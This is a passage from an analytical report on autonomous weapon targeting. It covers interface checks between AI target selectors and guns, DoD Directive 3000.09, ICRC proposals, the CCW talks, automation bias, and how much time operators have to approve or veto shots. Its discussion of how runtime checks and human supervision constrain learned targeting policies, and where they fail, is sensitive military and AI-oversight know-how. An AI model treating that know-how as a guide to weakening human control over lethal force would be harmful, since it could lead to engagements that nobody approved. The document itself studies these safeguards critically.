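Checks can also block feasible orders. In drives without faults, the predictive check rejected 8% of feasible orders when it looked four steps ahead. If a selector issued 1,000 orders, 50 of them impossible to carry out, a check with that error rate would block 76 feasible orders, more than the total number of impossible ones. The 8% figure is uncertain because the success rates published with it are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests as few as six drives per setting.

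The backup was a bigger weakness than detection in the 30 failed drives that Tsai and Hariri analysed under the predictive check. It took over in all 30 but could not rescue the mission, whereas detection was late or missing in only nine. The backup slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which was not enough in dense traffic or when the next checkpoint was hard to reach.

### Mission autonomy and flight autonomy

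The US Air Force is building a similar separation into its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The interface standard is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a briefing from May of that year, divides the software as follows:

| | Flight autonomy | Mission autonomy |
|---|---|---|
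| What it does | "Primary flight functions" | "Tactical and mission level functions" |
| Who builds it | The aircraft manufacturer | A separate software supplier |

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), flight autonomy covers taking off, keeping to a flight path and landing. Mission autonomy lets the aircraft take complex actions, such as finding a new route around a no-fly zone, on basic directions from a pilot in another aircraft. Target selection would naturally count as a tactical function, though the briefing does not mention it by name.

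The separation is meant to protect airworthiness, the official finding that an aircraft is safe to fly, and the government's freedom to change suppliers. The briefing lists "minimizes airworthiness impacts" among the benefits, and Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, explains that the Air Force can update mission software without affecting the safety-critical flight systems. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* announces contracts with six software suppliers, all of which must comply with A-GRA. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

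Flight tests show that the parts can work together. In February 2026, mission software from Collins Aerospace controlled a General Atomics YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent commands. General Atomics said the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy", but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports no figure for the error, which a contract between the layers would need. According to the U.S. Air Force's web page on the standard, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, Anduril's YFQ-44A switched from one company's mission software to another's during a single flight.

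According to the same page, operators can swap mission software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". Installation may be that quick, but testing each new pairing of software and aircraft could take much longer, as with the commanders and frozen policies in the simulated dogfights. Protecting airworthiness also does not by itself prevent a mistaken attack, because an airworthy aircraft can still fly towards the wrong target.

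### What a check can compute

Whether a check is possible depends on the data it needs.

| Question | Data needed | Can a program answer it at the interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the weapon reach the target in time? | The track, and the weapon's direction and speed | Yes, within the track's error |
| Does the order stay within speed and turning limits? | The weapon's known limits | Yes |
| Does the line of fire cross a closed area? | The weapon's aim and a map | Yes, if the map is up to date |
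| Is the track recent enough? | The time of measurement and a clock | Yes, if the clock is right |
| Is the IFF equipment working? | Reports from the equipment | Partly, because some faults go unreported |
| Is the object hostile? | IFF replies, flight plans, behaviour, intelligence | Usually not |
| Would an attack be lawful? | The target's military role and the likely harm to civilians | No |

Simple physics can set a limit on data age. Suppose a program predicts a drone's present position from its last measured position and speed. If the drone can accelerate at $a$, the prediction can be wrong by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after $t$ seconds. For a drone that accelerates at 10 metres per second squared, the error can reach 1.25 metres after half a second and five metres after one second. A designer who can tolerate an error of at most 1.25 metres would therefore reject any track older than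 half a second.

Such a check needs a clock that does not share the main system's faults. At Dhahran, a check that used the battery's own faulty time calculation might have missed the error. *GURU* describes the same concern in nuclear power stations, where a software fault can affect every identical copy of a control system at once. The established defence there is to build the backup differently from the main system.

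Identity is harder to check because a friendly aircraft can pass every physical test. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 was within reach. A check could still enforce part of the identification procedure, for example by blocking an order if nobody has queried the target's IFF in the last few seconds. That would confirm that someone had sent a query, but a missing reply would still be ambiguous.

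If a display marks an order as "valid" when the interface has checked only range, airspace and data age, an operator may think the system has confirmed the target's identity. The label "within reach" would be more accurate.

### After a rejected order

If the control layer rejects an order without giving a reason, the selector may repeat it. A policy like Palmas's chooses a target ten times a second. If its inputs do not change after a rejection, it will probably choose the same drone again, and the gun could stand idle while the two layers repeat the exchange.

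When the interface rejects an order, it should therefore give the reason and say how long the rejection will last. An exact solver could then set the kill probability for that interceptor and target to zero and recalculate. A learned policy would need to take the rejection as an input and be trained with it. The interface should also not silently change a bad order into a different one, which Autenrieb and Ostermann's program does when it receives an invalid target number.

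The system also needs a default action while the selector chooses again. In some cases, the reason for the rejection makes the default easy to choose. If the gun cannot reach the drone in time, holding fire loses nothing, because the shot would have missed. If the track is too old, the system can wait for a new measurement, provided there is time.

Doubt about identity is harder to handle. Runtime assurance worked on the X-62A because the aircraft could always turn away and fly level, but air defence has no such safe fallback. If the weapon holds fire, a missile may hit the people the weapon was defending, and if it continues, it may destroy a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

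The earlier threshold for firing, $F/(V+F)$, shows how much the right default can vary. Suppose only lives count and a missile would kill 100 people at a base. If the object might instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing reduces expected deaths whenever the chance that it is a missile exceeds 2/102, or about 2%. If it might be an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold is 290/390, or about 74%. With a 30% chance of a missile, the calculation favours firing in the first case and holding fire in the second, so a default fixed at the factory would be wrong in one of them.

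A reachability check can estimate the last moment at which a shot could still succeed. Holding fire until then leaves time for an IFF reply or a radio call that could change the decision, but it may leave no time for a second shot. After that moment, holding fire means letting the object through.

Commanders already use weapon control status to set a default for drones whose identity is uncertain. "Weapons free" lets a unit engage unidentified drones and "weapons tight" does not, so an interface that always held fire, or always continued, would override one of these settings. The check therefore needs the current status as an input, and its default has to change when the status does.

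## Where human approval and legal limits apply

The main distinction in rules on autonomous weapons is often the same one engineers make, between choosing a target and engaging it. Under US policy, a weapon is not autonomous if a person has selected the target, even if software aims, steers and times the shot. This rule is harder to apply when a program recommends the target and a person has a second or less to agree.

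### How US policy defines an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version treats a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Semi-autonomous systems engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

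In the semi-autonomous category, software may find and track objects, identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, decide when to fire, and guide the weapon to its target. The entire control layer and much of threat evaluation can therefore be automatic.

Palmas's policy could be part of an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, with the same network and guns in either case. If its choices went straight to the guns with no operator involved, the system would be autonomous. If an operator saw 50 drones approaching and selected all of them as a group, the policy would only put the selected targets in order and time the shots, which the directive allows in a semi-autonomous weapon.

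The group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks. A general class, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator could therefore select "the 50 drones now crossing the river" but not "any quadcopter".

The classification determines how much scrutiny a weapon receives. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review unless they also have a mode intended for autonomous operation.

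There is also an exemption for autonomous systems used for local defence of staffed installations, or of vehicles and ships with people on board, against mass attacks or attacks that leave little time to respond. An operator must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the system may select only "materiel" targets, which broadly means equipment rather than people. Guns that protect a staffed fuel depot from drones would probably qualify.

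This exemption depends on what the designers intend the weapon to engage. A new system that mistook crewed jets for missiles, as Patriot did in 2003, could still qualify because its designers would intend it to engage only missiles. The directive requires even exempt systems to pass the ordinary tests and legal review, but Patriot made this mistake even though tests had revealed the fault before the war.

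Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Retraining a target selector could be such a change, but the directive doesn't specify how different the new behaviour has to be. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

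The standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and none of these rules requires a person to approve every shot. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and analysts often cite a "human in the loop" requirement that US policy does not contain.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a 2016 statement in which the US defended the vague wording by arguing that the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a gun shooting at drones over a depot poses different risks from a drone searching a town for vehicles. But a standard with no fixed minimum is hard for outsiders to enforce.

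Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 directive kept many of the 2012 version's shortcomings, and called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. It also noted that the new definition of an autonomous weapon replaces "human operator" with "operator". This change matters little, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

The definitions may be changing again. A White House memorandum in mid-2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, a deadline that had passed by October. The memorandum also places accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations.

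### The Red Cross proposal and the United Nations talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The main concern is that the people using such a weapon will probably not know exactly who or what it will strike, or when and where.

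The ICRC supports prohibiting the most dangerous autonomous weapons, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. For the rest, it supports limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

A system with two layers could easily enforce several of these limits, using a map for the area, a clock for the duration and a counter for the number of shots. Limits on the type of target are much harder to enforce because they depend on correct identification, which a check at the interface usually cannot confirm.

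In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are inherently military, such as missiles and tanks. A civilian truck can become a lawful target when an army uses it to carry ammunition, but it is not military by nature. A commercial quadcopter fitted with a grenade is harder to classify, and it is one of the most common threats a drone defence has to stop.

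A learned target selector might violate the ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC singles out non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input. An engineer could make Palmas's policy deterministic by having it always choose the drone with the highest probability. But its behaviour would still be difficult to predict in a situation unlike its training, such as a raid that includes a friendly helicopter. A rule that required only repeatable behaviour would not prevent this problem.

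States discuss these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. One of its protocols banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread, which the ICRC cites as a precedent. In August 2026, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General jointly renewed their call for binding rules and described the convention's November conference as "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

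That conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few states were able to block the mandate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

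After more than ten years of discussion, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Any binding protocol is probably at least two years away. In the meantime, the general laws of war still apply, and Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Department of Defense.

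### Whether a recommendation leaves people in control

A program that only recommends targets falls outside both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions, because a person still makes the selection. Engineers call such a program a *decision-support system*, and Palmas uses this term for the trained policy. The paper describes the output as advice to "a downstream controller or human operator". These recipients are very different, because a controller would carry out the advice without anyone approving it.

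Palmas tested only the version without human approval. The simulated guns followed the policy immediately, so the policy's 18% reduction in damage doesn't account for the time a person would take to approve each order. Other researchers could delay every order by one second in the released simulator and measure how much of the reduction remains.

There is a good case for decision support. A person with 50 tracks to watch cannot compare every possible pairing of guns and drones, and a ranked list directs attention to the most urgent tracks. The person may also have information that the program lacks, such as a radio report that the target is friendly. If the recommendation is wrong, a named person can refuse it.

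One objection to relying on human approval is that an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen has handed the choice to the program. The weapon would then engage the same targets as in automatic mode, only slightly later, and the operator might take the blame for decisions the program had effectively made.

A high approval rate does not prove that this has happened. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A careful operator refuses 18 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10 good ones. A careless operator refuses 30 at random. Both approve about 97% of the recommendations.

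| | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 972 | 970 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 2 | About 19 |

The approval rates are almost identical, but the careless operator lets through nearly ten times as many mistakes. To tell which kind of operator a system has, an investigator needs to know what happened to the wrong recommendations.

*Automation bias*, or over-reliance, is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggest that it can occur in air defence, although the crews' trust was reasonable from their point of view, because the display did not show which classifications were doubtful.

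People can also trust a machine too little, as when the crew of the Vincennes reported that an aircraft was descending although their own radar showed otherwise. A rule telling operators to be more sceptical of computers might have prevented accidents caused by too much trust but done nothing to prevent this kind.

A controlled experiment could separate these effects by comparing trained operators who see the program's recommendations, including some planted mistakes, with trained operators who choose targets without help and with the program running alone. If the assisted group hit more friendly aircraft than the unaided group, the advice would be doing harm. The experimenters would also have to vary the time limit. They would need to keep some of the mistakes rare, because an operator who expects a mistake every few minutes will check more carefully than one who has seen none for a month.

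The directive requires operators to be trained in what a system can and cannot do, and it requires displays that trained operators can readily understand. Neither guarantees that an operator will catch a mistake. A more direct rule would require crews to reject a minimum share of planted mistakes in realistic exercises.

### The time available for approval

In Palmas's simulation, four guns can each receive a new target every tenth of a second, which allows up to 40 choices a second. The drones start roughly 130 to 160 metres from the centres of the protected zones and fly at 10 to 30 metres a second, so on a direct course they arrive in about 4 to 16 seconds. The policy could make more than 170 choices before the first drones arrive and 640 before the last.

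Many of these choices would repeat the previous one, so an operator might review only the changes, or only the shots. Each gun needs half a second to recharge, so together the guns could still fire up to eight shots a second. If one operator needed a second to approve each shot, the guns could fire at most once a second, and at no more than 16 of the 50 drones in a 16-second raid.

One second is also far too short to verify and identify a target, which Bertuccelli estimated takes a Patriot crew 10 to 60 seconds. An operator who approves in one second is mostly confirming that the recommendation looks normal.

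Four operators, one for each gun, would increase the rate of fire. If each operator approved the next target while the gun was recharging and turning, each gun could fire once a second, half its maximum rate. But the operators would still have only a second to consider each drone.

Other engagements leave much more time.

| Engagement | Time available | Targets | Time per target for one operator |
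|---|---|---|---|
| One quadcopter noticed 2 km away, flying at 20 metres a second | 100 seconds | 1 | 100 seconds |
| Autenrieb and Ostermann's simulated raid | 290 seconds | 10 | 29 seconds |
| Palmas's raid, if every drone flew at 10 metres a second | 13–16 seconds | 50 | About 0.3 seconds |
| Palmas's raid, if every drone flew at 30 metres a second | 4–5 seconds | 50 | About 0.1 seconds |

In the first two engagements, a person could review each target properly, although the time available per target also has to cover aiming and the weapon's flight. That is impossible in Palmas's raid. One operator spending ten seconds on each of 50 drones would need 500 seconds. Drones flying at 20 metres a second would cover ten kilometres in that time, so the defenders would have to detect and track every drone from that distance.

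Earlier detection would therefore improve human control more than a faster approval button would. Where earlier detection is not possible, people have to decide before the raid. They can set the value of each protected zone, close parts of the sky to fire, limit how long the system may operate, and choose when to switch it on.

These settings give people control only if the selector uses them. An exact solver does, but Palmas's policy has no input for zone values, so a commander who changed them would have to wait for engineers to retrain the policy. Designers who want commanders to set priorities should make those priorities an input to the network and vary them during training.

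A stop command is still useful during a raid, but it cannot prevent the first mistake. Four guns firing at their maximum rate could take 16 shots in the two seconds an operator might need to notice a problem and press the button.

### Approval of a target, approval of a group, and a veto

The three main ways for people to supervise a weapon are to approve each target, to approve a group of targets, or to watch the system choose targets and stop it if something looks wrong. Academic discussions usually call approval "human in the loop" and watching with a veto "human on the loop". Just Security roughly matches these terms to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories.

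| Form of supervision | If the person does not respond | What the person needs from the control layer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | The weapon holds fire | Whether the weapon can reach the target, the last moment to approve, and what lies behind the target |
| Approval of a group | The weapon holds fire | Which tracks are in the group, and any that have joined, left or become uncertain |
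| Supervision with a veto | The weapon fires | The next target, the time until firing, and confirmation that a stop command has worked |

The second column may matter more than the technology. Suppose an operator is too busy to respond in time to 70% of targets. If the operator must approve each target, the weapon would not engage those targets, and some of them might hit the people it was defending. If the operator has only a veto, the weapon would engage all of them without a human decision. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ in much the same way.

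#### Approving each target

Operators need to know how long they have to decide. If the display shows only "approve" and "refuse", an operator may answer at once for fear of being late. A countdown to the last useful shot would let the operator use the remaining time for an IFF query or a radio call.

The operator also needs to know where a missed shot or falling wreckage might land. The laws of war require attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and that harm depends partly on the angle of fire. Two guns may be equally likely to hit a drone, but only one may be firing towards a town. If the selector reports only a target number, the operator who has to weigh the harm can't see this difference.

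An approval should lapse when the facts it was based on change. If the tracking program gives an approved drone's number to another object, the approval should not transfer to that object. The approval should also lapse if a new IFF reply arrives before the shot.

#### Approving a group

Group approval replaces 50 decisions with one, which makes it the most realistic way for a person to select targets during a swarm attack. But that one decision also approves firing on any object in the group that was wrongly identified as hostile. If each of the 50 objects independently has a 99% chance of being hostile, there is only a 61% chance that all of them are. At 99.9% each, the chance rises to 95%. Real errors are often related, because objects flying together usually belong to the same side, so the true risk could be much lower. The greatest danger is that the group includes a friendly aircraft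 that happens to be flying near the swarm.

The approved group should therefore be a fixed list of tracks, not an area of sky. A helicopter that entered the area after approval would not be on the list, so the weapon could not engage it without a new decision. If the tracks came too close together for the sensors to tell them apart, the control layer would need to report that the list was no longer reliable.

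Approval to attack a group of targets becomes weaker as time passes. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have separated to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one, or how far the commander would be responsible if the drones hit something else.

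If the tanks could travel at 30 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. A drone that found a tank there would have to decide whether it belonged to the original group, which would mean selecting a target again, this time without a person. An expiry time on the approval would solve most of this problem, but it would also abort some attacks on the right tanks.

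The link back to the operator may fail too. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, but the drones' software allowed them to continue if they lost the radio signal. After such a loss, an operator who learned something new could not have withdrawn approval. For such weapons, all the conditions for stopping have to be loaded before launch.

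#### Supervising with a veto

A veto is useful only if the operator learns of a shot before the gun fires. In Palmas's simulation, a gun that has recharged can fire as soon as it locks on, so displaying each shot would leave the operator no time to veto it. An engineer could add a one-second warning, but a drone would fly another 10 to 30 metres in that time. The operator would also have to monitor four guns at once.

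The directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request input from the operator. Palmas's policy cannot do either, so the control layer or a separate monitor would have to do so.

The operator also needs to know which equipment is working. The directive calls for "transparent feedback on system status", which the crew of Gettysburg did not have. A veto works only if someone is ready to use it, and the officer monitoring Gettysburg from the carrier did not intervene in time.

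Engineers can build a weapon that lets an operator either approve each attack in advance or veto it. Anduril, an American weapons company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who can intervene during the drone's mission. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive described a stricter arrangement in which the operator has to approve each attack. The difference may be only a setting and an order to use it, in which case inspecting the hardware would not reveal how much control people have.

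### Targeting tools in 2026

Military planners already use software that recommends targets. In the war in Iran, AI is "automating or advising on" steps before and after weapons are aimed and fired, according to Just Security. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) repeats earlier media reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, running on Anthropic's language model Claude, to select targets for operations against Iran. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with a reason to portray US forces unfavourably, and its short summary does not explain how officers checked the recommendations.

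The same article cites a Western report that the Pentagon has revised its doctrine on targeting. Under the current rules, people initiate actions. The new doctrine reportedly describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, and says that the speed of future wars and opponents' progress in AI could require full autonomy. If the report is accurate, the change would shift people's role from approving actions towards vetoing them.

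Speed is a strong argument for letting software choose between incoming drones when defending against a swarm, as the time calculation shows. Forbidding this could lead to the deaths of the people the defence is meant to protect. The directive makes the related point that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". The ICRC's second tier would also allow such a defence if it operated in a small area for a short time, against objects that are military by nature.

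Speed is a weaker argument for automating planned strikes on fixed targets than for automating interception, because planners can often take hours to check a building. If they approve a long list of buildings in a few minutes, the pressure comes from the number of targets that commanders want to attack. Critics worry most about automating these strikes, because a wrong entry on the list can lead to the deaths of people who posed no threat. The ICRC argues that recent high-technology wars have brought widespread devastation rather than the better protection of civilians that promoters of new weapons often promise.

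Advocates can fairly reply that planners made serious mistakes before they had such software, and that a program that combines more intelligence might reduce them. To test this, an investigator would need to know how many recommendations were mistaken, how many of those mistakes people caught, and the same figures for planning without the software. The number of targets a system produced in a day would not show whether it reduced mistakes.

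Weapons that select their own targets also exist. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous weapon for attack, though the Pentagon has not directly denied fielding one.

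Directive 3000.09 may not cover some targeting tools. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes systems that are not weapons. A target selector connected to a gun would be part of a weapon system, so the directive's testing rules would apply. If the same selector were used in a planning office to send a list of targets to officers, who then ordered an attack, those rules might not apply.

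It would be strange if the directive's testing and training rules covered only weapons that can fire, because a mistake in target selection can be just as deadly when it comes from software that only recommends targets. Just Security makes a similar point about planning software and networks that connect many weapons, where the most important automated decisions may happen outside any single weapon. An updated directive could apply those rules to any program that recommends targets, whether or not it can fire.
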